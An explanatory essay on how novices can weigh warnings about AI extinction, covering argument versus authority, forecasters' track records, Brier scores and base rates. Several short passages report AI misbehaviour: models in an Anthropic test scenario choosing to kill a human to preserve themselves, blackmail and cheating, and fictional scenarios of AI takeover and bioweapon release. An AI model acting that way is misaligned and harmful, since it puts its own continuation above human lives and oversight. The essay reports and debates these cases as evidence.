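The novice's reading doesn't narrow the gap, and in this example it widens it slightly. The expert's reading cuts the gap roughly in half and can also reverse the order. An uncredentialed author whom the expert approves (0.37) is a slightly better bet than a credentialed author nobody has read (0.34), but an uncredentialed author whom only the novice approves (0.18) is a much worse one.

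Yudkowsky's rule that argument screens off authority holds to the extent that the reader is good at judging arguments. It is good advice for a decision theorist reading his decision theory, but poor advice for most people who pick up his book at an airport. Those readers can rely on an expert's assessment where one exists, so they can learn more from academics' reviews of MIRI's papers than from knowing about his schooling.

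### Institutions that fail in plain sight

Yudkowsky also argues that the experts may be less reliable than they look. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about why institutions fail and when an outsider can tell. In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the book one of the finest things Yudkowsky had written. He said it asks when, if ever, people are justified in acting as if they know better than the leading experts.

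Economics partly explains how outsiders can be right when an institution is wrong. Hardly anyone can predict that Microsoft's share price will move 5 percent over the next six months, because anyone who could would trade on it until the opportunity vanished. Most institutions have no similar way of correcting mistakes. The people who run a central bank don't earn large bonuses when the economy does well, so they can keep making a mistake that outsiders can see. Mistakes can also last because the people in charge can't get information that others have, or because everyone would gain from changing together but nobody gains from changing alone.

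The book's main example is the Bank of Japan. Yudkowsky had concluded from economics blogs that its policy was costing the country trillions of dollars, and after new leadership changed the policy, he pointed to real growth of 2.3 percent where output had been falling. This support is weaker than it sounds, because Japan's economy had also grown in 2010 and 2012, before the change, and one growth figure can't show what a policy did. He also got the idea from people who wrote about economics, some of them professionals, so he was largely choosing between experts, which is easier than outdoing them all.

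*Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017) is a dialogue in which Yudkowsky imagines himself in 2010, telling a skeptic named Pat that his Harry Potter fan fiction has about a 10 percent chance of enormous success, including more reviews than any of the 500,000 other stories on its site. Pat puts the chance at 0.1 percent and asks what he has written before and which established authors he has consulted. Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license". He had already read the best of the competition, and he says this made the number of competitors irrelevant to his estimate.

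The story did succeed, but Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue after he knew that, and readers don't need expertise to decide whether they like a story. He also has his 2010 self say that physics is different because many good stories are possible, while a physicist has to find the one true law, which isn't realistic without working alongside other physicists. A few pages later he describes AI alignment, the problem of getting a powerful AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, as "a very abstract, very highly constrained task". By his own account, alignment is closer to physics than to fan fiction.

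The dialogue is more convincing about new fields. Another skeptic, Maude, says that if alignment were so important, Yudkowsky wouldn't be one of the only people working on it. He answers that grantmakers don't lose money by neglecting an important problem, and that if funders had studied this one and rejected it, they would have left some analysis behind. He says that in 2010 only his institute and one at Oxford had a reasonable claim to be working on alignment. No university had a department for it, so nobody could hold a degree in it. A novice therefore couldn't use the lack of a degree to judge whether someone's warning was right.

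This applies only to credentials that don't exist. Yudkowsky mentions that Einstein was a patent examiner who didn't get his doctorate until 1905, but Einstein published his famous papers of that year in a leading physics journal, where physicists could check them. Founders of a new field can publish in established neighboring fields, as MIRI's logicians did. The excuse has also weakened over time, as the 81 peer-reviewed papers in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil's review show.

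Yudkowsky warns in *Inadequate Equilibria* that sloppy people will find a broken institution wherever they look for one. Bad incentives explain how a field could be wrong, but nearly every field has some, including AI safety, which depends on donors who fear AI. Someone still has to show that the experts have made a particular mistake, and the novice then has to judge that argument.

### Arguments that convince everybody

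Many novices have good reason not to trust themselves with that task. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander explained why in Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first posted in 2013. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and claimed that Venus had been a comet. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct. Then Alexander read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been fooled. Then he read the replies to those rebuttals, and they convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all.

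Alexander escaped by reading other cranks. One traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and another to giant waves from a meteor strike. Each seemed to have proved their theory, but they couldn't all be right. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should accept what archaeology professors believe, however convincing anyone else sounded.

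This is the right response if false arguments convince you as often as true ones. In the example above, a novice who approves 70 percent of both good and poor work gets a likelihood ratio of 1. The chances therefore stay at 0.34 and 0.14 however impressive the book was, and the novice has only the credential to go by.

The objection is especially strong against Yudkowsky, who has been practicing his arguments for over twenty years and whose fiction has a large and devoted audience. If his book persuades a reader, that is mostly evidence of his skill at persuasion. Polished reassurance from a company with a good communications department deserves the same suspicion.

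But Alexander still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, except for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also admits that people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but are the only ones who can discover that something everyone believes is wrong. The rule also protects whatever the reader already thinks, so someone who grew up among astrologers would use it to dismiss astronomy.

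### What a novice can still check

How he stopped believing Velikovsky also suggests a test readers can try on themselves. They can read the best case for catastrophe and then the best case against it. If both seem unanswerable, their reactions can't help them judge this subject. If one still looks weak after its defenders have replied, the readers' reactions may be of some use.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), is a good opposing text for this purpose. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, so they have a stake in the answer too. They begin by noting that critics think what the company is doing will destroy the world.

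A reader with no training in computer science can judge some parts of the dispute, such as whether each side answers its critics. Barnett and colleagues object that AI will grow more powerful gradually, which would leave time to find and fix problems. Yudkowsky and Soares had already replied to this objection in their online supplement, with a story about enslaved dragons that will roast their owners once grown, however slowly they grow. Any reader can see that the reply addresses the objection, but that its only evidence is a fictional example.

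Readers can also check whether sources say what people claim they say. The supplement lists six kinds of bad behavior by existing AI systems, including several models that chose to kill a human to preserve themselves. The list also states that this happened in a hypothetical scenario constructed by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Someone who had heard only about the killing would come away with a very different impression.

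Several checks like these can add up. Suppose a novice makes three checks with independent results, and good work passes each one 70 percent of the time and poor work 30 percent. Passing all three multiplies the odds that the work is good by (70/30)³, or about 12.7. The uncredentialed author's chance of being right then rises from 0.14 to 0.33, close to the 0.37 that an expert's approval would give.

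In practice, these checks are not fully independent, because a careful crank will both cite accurately and answer critics fluently. A commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* pointed out in 2024 that one flaw can ruin an argument, as it can a proof, and that a partial evaluation may miss it. The checks are therefore better at identifying bad work than at confirming that work is good.

### Proofs that computers check

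In mathematics, a computer can now do much of an expert reader's job. Someone writes the proof in the language of a program such as Lean, which accepts it only if every step follows from the rules, regardless of who wrote it.

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a paper signed by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation over the complex numbers maps some line into itself. This lets mathematicians break the transformation into simpler pieces. For decades they didn't know whether something similar always holds in a Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions. In the paper, Claude constructs a transformation for which it fails.

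In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the small website Go Check Yourself reports that it rebuilt the proof from Anthropic's files and ran it through three separate checking programs, all of which accepted it. When the site removed a condition that the theorem needs, the proof failed, as it should.

Per Enflo, who had solved the problem for a wider class of spaces in the 1980s, posted a preprint in 2023 arguing for the opposite answer in Hilbert spaces. A novice going by credentials would have backed Enflo over an author with no degree or academic position. The checked proof shows that Enflo's answer was wrong, and readers can know this without waiting for a journal's referees.

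Amateurs can also benefit when work is judged on its merits. BBC Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma* reports that Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician, had spent seven years on a problem posed by Paul Erdős, number 1196 on a well-known list, when he received an unexpected email containing the answer. An amateur had found it, with the help of AI according to Linternaute's *Mathématiques : l'homme qui travaillait depuis 7 ans à déchiffrer une énigme* (2026). Few people were better placed than Lichtman to judge the solution, and he could do so without knowing the sender's credentials.

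But computer checking doesn't remove the need for experts. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, warns that a program can confirm a proof of the wrong statement. Its example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. If the two-line version carelessly allows any natural numbers, it is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept it as a properly written statement, though it would reject any proof of it.

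The post also examines 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Someone who knows both Lean and the subject has to compare the statement in the code with the one in the paper. That is much less work than checking the proof, but a novice can't do it and so has to trust the person who made the comparison instead of the author.

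### Why nobody can check the forecast this way

A proof can pass this kind of test because everything needed to check it is on the page, but a forecast also depends on facts about the world. Critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* dispute its premises about future machines, and few dispute that extinction follows from them. Someone could translate the premises into Lean and confirm that extinction follows, but Lean can't be used to check whether the premises are true.

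The usual alternative to proof is experiment. Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a hostile superintelligence, but they do ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about today's systems. Their main charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares have none. Millions of people use AI every day in situations it never encountered in training, and hardly anyone catches it plotting to kill humanity. According to the essay, whenever Yudkowsky and Soares encounter evidence like this, they conclude that their theory was compatible with it.

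Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered much of this. They argue that AI companies repeatedly train their models to sound friendly, so a model would sound friendly whatever it would do with more power. They also argue that an AI people can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that they compare this to engineers expecting a spacecraft tested only on Earth to survive near Mars.

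Barnett and colleagues reply that this reasoning would make anyone look sinister. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be planning to poison everybody, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence. This comparison leaves out the training, which is the point it is meant to answer. Nobody rewarded the coworker millions of times for handing out cookies, and people know a lot about what other humans want.

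Yudkowsky and Soares do have a problem with consistency, though, because they can't count an AI's bad behavior as evidence and dismiss its good behavior as noise. They say that the bad behavior on their list is what their theory predicts, in contrast with the theory that AI is easy to make nice. If so, good behavior has to count against them at least a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such misbehavior had a 90 percent chance of appearing if they are right and a 60 percent chance if they are wrong. Seeing it multiplies the odds that they are right by 1.5. Not seeing it would have multiplied those odds by 10/40, or 0.25.

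Their critics are inconsistent too. Barnett and colleagues call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also argue that the six examples count against it, because blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all very human. If the theory were compatible with everything, no evidence could count against it. A weaker charge is easier to defend, that its authors treat the theory as predictive only when they like the results.

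Much of the reassurance is equally hard to test. Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company found and patched problems, and they expect this to continue. But none of those models could have taken over the world, so their record can't show whether the method will work on one that could. In what seems the fairest reading of the dispute, Kraus finds that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect such a sharp break between the two kinds of system, and also thinks it is far too early for the skeptics to say they have been proved right.

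Both sides could make their arguments easier to judge by committing to predictions in advance. In the story Yudkowsky and Soares tell in their book, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by the end of its training, and it later takes over the world. In November 2026 people using a real AI proved the hypothesis, and the volunteers behind Lean announced their "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). No takeover followed, but this doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because they offered Sable as an illustration. The proof would have led to a real test of their argument if they had said in advance what an AI that good at mathematics would do next.

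## The case for judging people by their past predictions

Yudkowsky has been making public predictions about technology since the late 1990s, and the dates for some of them have passed. Checking those predictions takes much less skill than checking his arguments. For example, a reader who can't follow his writing about molecular machines can still see that these machines hadn't transformed the world by 2010.

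Goldman ranked track records highly because speaking fluently can't make a wrong prediction correct. Track records are also especially relevant to warnings about AI, which are largely forecasts, since someone who has forecast well before may do it again.

### Garfinkel's six examples

In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to lose control of AI and could only hope to "die with dignity". The post contained few new arguments but alarmed many readers. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thought they were taking Yudkowsky's word for it. He argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk any more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at a low to middle single-digit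 percentage, which he called extremely high.

Garfinkel's earliest example concerns nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom. In an essay last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought somebody was virtually certain to misuse it and that it could destroy the planet, so he wanted superintelligent AI to arrive first. As Garfinkel understands the history, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first set out to build a superintelligence itself.

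By 2001 the institute was predicting that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It was also designing a programming language for building that AI, called Flare, and promised in the documentation that Flare would solve problems no other language realistically could. In 2005 Yudkowsky was still writing as though a few brilliant people using his theory could build such an AI. None of this work led to the AI systems people use today.

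The third example comes from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement finding some deep insights and writing an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, which would then rapidly surpass everyone. His reasons included the small size of the human genome, which fits in less than a gigabyte, and the large gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees, which he attributed to a small difference in brain design. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and accumulated knowledge. Garfinkel thinks Hanson was closer to right, because recent progress has depended on enormous amounts of computing and data. He also points out that a mind with a short description might still take a great deal of computing to train.

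Only part of Yudkowsky's prediction has failed. He was wrong to expect that a small team with little computing power would build advanced AI. His claim that an AI could set off an intelligence explosion by improving itself is still open, and some forecasters now expect this to happen soon.

Garfinkel's other examples are less like predictions. He says that in the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50 percent, based on arguments that still had large gaps. He thinks Yudkowsky also relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", which draw conclusions about how advanced AI will behave from a theorem that anyone with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if maximizing some quantity. He also complains that Yudkowsky has never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

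A novice can check Yudkowsky's predicted date for nanotechnology but can't judge whether coherence arguments work. A novice who counts the coherence arguments against Yudkowsky is trusting Garfinkel's assessment of a technical argument, which is what looking at track records was supposed to avoid.

### Selected misses and omitted successes

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" in the heading above them, and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. This is a serious limitation, because finding six misses does almost nothing to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. A critic could easily find six among 100 predictions whether the forecaster got 80 of them right or only 20.

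Garfinkel later explained that he had been reading old papers and mailing lists, and got the impression that some dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. He wrote down the examples that came to mind, then realized he couldn't show that they were representative. He also conceded that he hadn't properly supported his main claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky, and that he might drop the example about coherence arguments. He still thought the record suggested a bias toward dramatic, overconfident predictions.

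Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was about 20 when he wrote about nanotechnology, and that holding it against him was like digging up someone's bad high-school essay. On his website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He also warned that his prediction about transhuman AI was only a guess and depended on funding. Garfinkel answered that very few people that age conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organization to deal with it. He also thought Yudkowsky's old forecast was strikingly similar to his current one.

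Garfinkel has the stronger argument, because a prediction remains part of someone's record even after they disown it, though an error from 1999 should count for less than one from 2019. Evidence that Yudkowsky now makes forecasts differently would help his case. In a 2021 dialogue he mentioned his old dates and explained that hardly anyone in 1999 knew to spread their probability over a range of years. He also said that he avoids naming particular years because he considers it harmful to clear thinking. That may protect him from false precision, but it also leaves readers with fewer predictions to check.

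Hanson's record also has flaws. Garfinkel mentions in a footnote that Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing down facts and rules by hand, which now looks like a dead end. He adds that some of Yudkowsky's other views in the debate were more reasonable than Hanson's. A reader who trusted Yudkowsky less because of what he said in 2008, and then adopted Hanson's views about AI, would be ignoring the evidence against Hanson.

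The largest omission from the list is Yudkowsky's work on AI safety, the subject that made him famous. He was writing about how to make a powerful AI safe when almost nobody else was, and governments and AI companies now employ people to work on it. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to Garfinkel that this early work matters far more than his wrong predictions. Ngo said that most people with no embarrassing predictions never made any big claims, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky is probably overconfident, but thought that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously.

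Ngo suggested correcting Yudkowsky's confidence instead of ignoring him. Suppose that he is 90 percent sure of the claims behind his research and that everyone else in the field gives them 10 percent. Ngo would cut the 90 in half and then give it 30 percent of the weight:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

The result is about 20 percent, twice what someone who ignored Yudkowsky would say. Ngo thought a difference of that size would seldom change a decision. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, disagreed. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent. If that figure is right, work to prevent extinction from a pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest, whereas at 50 percent it matters in half of them.

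Yudkowsky's early attention to AI safety is a good reason to read him. Readers who dismissed the whole subject in 2005 because of his nanotechnology forecast would have missed something important. But his early attention is a much weaker reason to adopt his estimate of the probability of human extinction. Garfinkel points out that the first person to take an idea seriously may have done so because they were too confident, and may have become attached to it since.

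### The Olympiad and the Brier score

Yudkowsky has made at least one prediction specific enough to score against a rival's. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, also takes the danger of an AI takeover seriously, but he expected AI to improve more smoothly than Yudkowsky did. In late 2021 the two looked for something they would predict differently and settled on whether, by 2025, an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16 percent chance and Christiano gave it 8 percent. Christiano published both numbers in February 2022.

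In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, earning 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky had been closer. To say how much closer takes a scoring rule, and the usual one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25 every time. Taking Yudkowsky's number as exactly 16 percent, the scores are:

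| Forecaster | Stated chance of gold | Score if AI wins gold | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 0.01 |

Yudkowsky won, but both men did much worse than a coin toss would have, because they thought a gold medal was unlikely and it happened by the deadline. Reports that Yudkowsky "predicted" it therefore give him too much credit.

The evidence is also modest in Bayesian terms. Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so the likelihood ratio is 2. A novice who had thought them equally likely to be the better guide to AI progress should now put Yudkowsky's chance at two in three. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.84/0.92, or about 0.91, and the novice would have moved only slightly toward Christiano.

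The Brier score, where lower is better, is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by saying what they really think. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if they say 70 percent. They expect 0.30 if they say 100 percent to sound impressive, and 0.25 if they say 50 percent to sound cautious. Exaggerating confidence and hedging therefore both tend to worsen a forecaster's score, but it takes many questions to see this because luck dominates any single score. The rule also requires stated probabilities, and Yudkowsky gave none for the dates in his early writing.

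### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee with a philosophy degree, has a better-known record on AI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he posted "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. It included popular chatbots, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, programs that link together many steps of a language model's reasoning, and American restrictions on selling AI chips to China, all of which later happened.

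Kokotajlo's misses are informative too, because he is known for alarming forecasts and yet expected several developments later than they happened. He expected the chip restrictions in 2024, and they came in 2022. He expected AI to match expert players at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, in 2025, but Meta announced a system that played at about that level in 2022. He expected the age of the AI assistant to begin in 2026, by which time hundreds of millions of people had been using one for years. On politics he erred in the other direction, expecting propaganda and censorship by AI to divide the internet into separate ideological territories.

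This is an impressive record for a five-year forecast, and Kokotajlo achieved it without any of the credentials that count in Anderson's ranking. It is still hard to score numerically, because he wrote a story without probabilities. A grader has to decide how close a prediction must be to count as correct, and graders who like him will be more generous.

"AI 2027", which Kokotajlo published with Scott Alexander and others in April 2025, is a more ambitious story. In it, AI becomes better at coding than the best human engineers in early 2027, takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills nearly everybody in mid-2030.

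As of December 2026, readers can check only the scenario's opening against events. The broad outline has held up. Agents were unreliable in 2025, and newer systems now do much of the programming at the leading laboratories. At least one early number was too optimistic about AI. The scenario's team forecast that agents would score 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best systems that summer scored about 75 percent.

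The main prediction isn't due yet. Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, updated its forecast on November 10, 2026. According to wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), the group's consensus is that an AI able to match the staff of an AI laboratory will arrive sometime in 2027 on the current path. Kokotajlo and the group had pushed their dates back to around 2030 in late 2025, then moved them earlier again during 2026. A forecast that moves this much in about a year needs wide margins of error, and returning to the original date doesn't confirm it.

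Forecasts of fast AI progress have generally done well lately. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions, and his own, with the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly all had been too slow. The exceptions were mostly the heads of AI companies, whose predictions were a little too fast. "AI 2027" therefore deserves more attention than most readers would have given it in 2025. But no one has yet seen an AI do what the scenario describes for late 2027, and the killing it describes in 2030 depends on further untested assumptions.

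### Pinker and other skeptics

Most of this scrutiny has fallen on people who warn about AI, but those who reassure the public make predictions too. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychology professor and one of the best-known skeptics of AI doom scenarios, argued against them in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, October 2026) reviews what he has said about language models since then.

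Alexander traces Pinker's doubts about further progress to 2019, around the time of GPT-2, but his clearest example comes from a 2022 dispute. The psychologist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 failed at simple problems, such as counting the trophies on a table after someone adds a third. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making these mistakes. In Aaronson (2022), *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson recalls that GPT-3's abilities impressed him and Alexander more, while its blunders impressed Pinker and Marcus more. Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it" when asked whether each new model would avoid its predecessor's blunders.

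GPT-4 could add one trophy to two. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models at the time couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said he doubted the technology would "improve exponentially". By the time of his letter, Alexander could report that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow.

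This is a poor record on the subject in dispute, and Pinker's academic standing did not prevent it. But it has the same weaknesses as Garfinkel's list. The examples were chosen by an opponent who had been on the winning side of the 2022 argument and helped write "AI 2027". "I doubt it" could also mean any probability below one half. If Pinker meant 40 percent, he would score 0.36 on the trophies, which is better than either man did on the Olympiad.

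Pinker also said in 2022 that even if larger models avoided the blunders, this wouldn't show that they were approaching general intelligence, a concept he considers meaningless. He thinks of intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, each good at some problems and not others. His wrong predictions therefore weaken his claim to know what language models can't do, but don't refute his reasons for expecting humanity to survive them.

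Pinker's long reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), appeared on November 23 and opened with a quotation of the passage in "AI 2027" in which the AI releases biological weapons in major cities. Pinker noted that 2027, the year the scenario's team had called most likely, was about six weeks away, though he acknowledged that their median dates were somewhat later. He also noted that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at one in five to one in three.

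Pinker was right to apply the test to Alexander, but 2027 is the scenario's date for superhuman AI, and the passage he quotes is set in mid-2030. It is too early to fault the scenario's timing, but if AI research still depends on people in December 2027, the scenario will have missed its most likely date, and readers should count that against it.

Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker's description of the extinction odds as "moods with decimal points". Pinker has a point, since no one will ever score a single probability of extinction. But people who give probabilities for many smaller questions can find out how accurate their estimates are. "Perhaps, though I doubt it" also expresses a mood, and it is harder to prove wrong because it has no number attached.

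Other skeptics have done worse than Pinker. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the forecasts of Ed Zitron, the AI skeptic he had seen cited most widely. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that firms like Google no longer knew how to grow. In 2025 Meta's revenue rose 22 percent and its operating income rose 20 percent, while both measures rose 15 percent at Google's parent company. Luu's criticism is not limited to AI skeptics, since in 2022 he reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists and found them generally wrong as well.

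Zitron's record is a good reason to ignore him on the finances of technology companies. It is very weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because a company can prosper whether or not its products will eventually kill everyone. Readers often draw conclusions about one question from the other, partly because people's views on different questions about AI tend to go together. Looking back on predictions for 2025, a writer at The Argument complained about people who conclude that AI will have no economic effect because they hate it, or that it will smoothly make everyone richer because they like technology, and whose predictions had done strikingly badly.

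### From capabilities to extinction

The correct predictions made by people who warn about AI have mostly been about what AI would be able to do. An extinction forecast also requires predictions about what goals AI would have and whether anyone could stop it. A novice might think there is a 50 percent chance of superhuman AI within ten years and a 10 percent chance that it would kill everyone if it came, which gives a 5 percent chance of extinction by that route. If Kokotajlo's record persuades the novice to raise the first number to 90 percent, the total rises to 9 percent. That is a big change but still far below Yudkowsky's estimate. To reach his estimate, the novice would have to raise the second number, and neither the Olympiad nor "What 2026 Looks Like" gives much reason to do that.

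Nobody knows how well forecasting skill carries over from one kind of question to another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, raises this problem about AI forecasters, which now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions such as who will win an election. He lists conditional questions among the unsolved challenges, such as how a particular party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The forecast by Yudkowsky and Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also conditional. If governments ban superintelligence and nobody builds it, no one will be able to score that forecast, even if it was right.

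Even a complete and accurate set of records can mislead. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once a round and revises their estimate, some more carefully than others, and all of them can see how well the others have predicted the tosses so far. In one version, the scientists rank one another but rely only on their own tosses. In the other, they also shift their estimates toward those of the scientists with the best records. Shifting toward the best predictors made the community less accurate, and it made being consulted often a weaker sign that a scientist was right.

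This happens because the community settles too early on the opinions of a few people. Someone who starts well, perhaps through luck, attracts followers, and the followers' own evidence then counts for less. The result concerns communities whose members influence one another, so it doesn't mean that a novice checking old predictions alone will go wrong. It is more worrying for the rationalists and effective altruists, whom Lewis had already accused of deferring to a few of their own thinkers. If thousands of them move toward Yudkowsky because he beat Christiano on one question, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that one result.

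Huang also mentions that top scientists may have worse records than mediocre colleagues because they work only on extremely difficult questions while the colleagues stick to easy ones. Her simulation leaves this problem out. Ngo defends Yudkowsky on similar grounds. Tournaments deal with the problem by asking everyone the same questions, but Yudkowsky, Pinker and Zitron have never answered a common list, so ranking them means comparing their answers to different questions.

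Some people who warn about AI make predictions with near deadlines. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom wennerberg quotes, put the chance at "maybe 20%" that within a year problems with misaligned AI would stop people going about life normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as a major war. Readers can check this forecast in November 2027. If none of this has happened, Shlegeris will have a good Brier score of 0.04, but the result will hardly distinguish him from someone who said 2 percent, since the likelihood ratio will be only 0.80/0.98, or 0.82. If he made the same forecast five years running and nothing happened, the ratio would fall to about 0.36, and readers would have good reason to think he was exaggerating.

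## What base rates say, for doubt and for alarm

Many people who issue warnings have never made a prediction that anyone could score. A novice can still ask how similar warnings from other people turned out, much as an insurer prices a new driver's policy using the records of similar drivers. The share of those warnings that proved right is a base rate, and the set of similar cases is a reference class.

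Both sides of the AI dispute use base rates, drawing opposite conclusions from reasonable points about the past. In 2017 Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that major inventions often seem decades away, even to scientists, only five years before they arrive. In MetaFilter's discussion of the essay, *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), one reader replied that AI "has been ten years away for much longer than I have been alive".

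### Failed prophecies and failed proofs

The Guardian's 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions Malthus and Y2K. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always outrun the food supply, but there are now about eight times as many people, and most of them eat better. Y2K was the fear that computers would fail on January 1, 2000, because many programs stored years as two digits, but few failed. No prediction of the end of humanity has come true, so by this count the success rate is zero.

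Y2K is an awkward example of a false alarm, though, because programmers spent years fixing the software beforehand. If governments banned superintelligence and nothing terrible happened, people might call that a false alarm too. Overpopulation is a clearer case. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Alexander writes that the panic led to the forced sterilization of millions, and that a more serious global response would have been far worse.

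Doubters can also count how often people who claim a spectacular breakthrough turn out to be right. P versus NP, an open question in computer science, asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. A million-dollar prize for settling it attracts many attempts. Woeginger's *The P-versus-NP page* (2016) has 116 numbered entries, none of which settled the question. When the list had only 43 entries, the security expert Schneier advised readers in *P = NP* (2008) to ignore all such papers.

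Even after zero successes in 116 attempts, the next attempt could have a small chance of success. If each had a chance p of being right, the chance of all of them failing would be (1 − p)¹¹⁶, which drops below 5 percent once p is more than about 2.6 percent. The true success rate is therefore probably lower than that. The calculation treats the entries as independent, which overstates the evidence, since several people appear on the list repeatedly.

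But the list also includes university researchers, papers from refereed journals and an April Fool's joke. Yampolskiy, one of the professors who warn about AI, has an entry from 2011. The professors failed just as often as the amateurs, so the list is good evidence that the problem is hard but no evidence of how much a degree helps.

Specialists mostly use this base rate to decide how to spend their time. A post by Computational Complexity (2009) says that for most people in the field, debunking these proofs isn't worth the effort. In *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, Aaronson tells readers not to look at the author's credentials, because doing so has led mathematicians into catastrophic mistakes, and he checks the content instead. Some easy problems closely resemble the hard ones, so anyone claiming to prove that the hard ones can't be solved quickly should be able to explain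 at once why the proof doesn't also apply to the easy ones. Aaronson is fairly sure that this test alone had ruled out every attempt he had seen.

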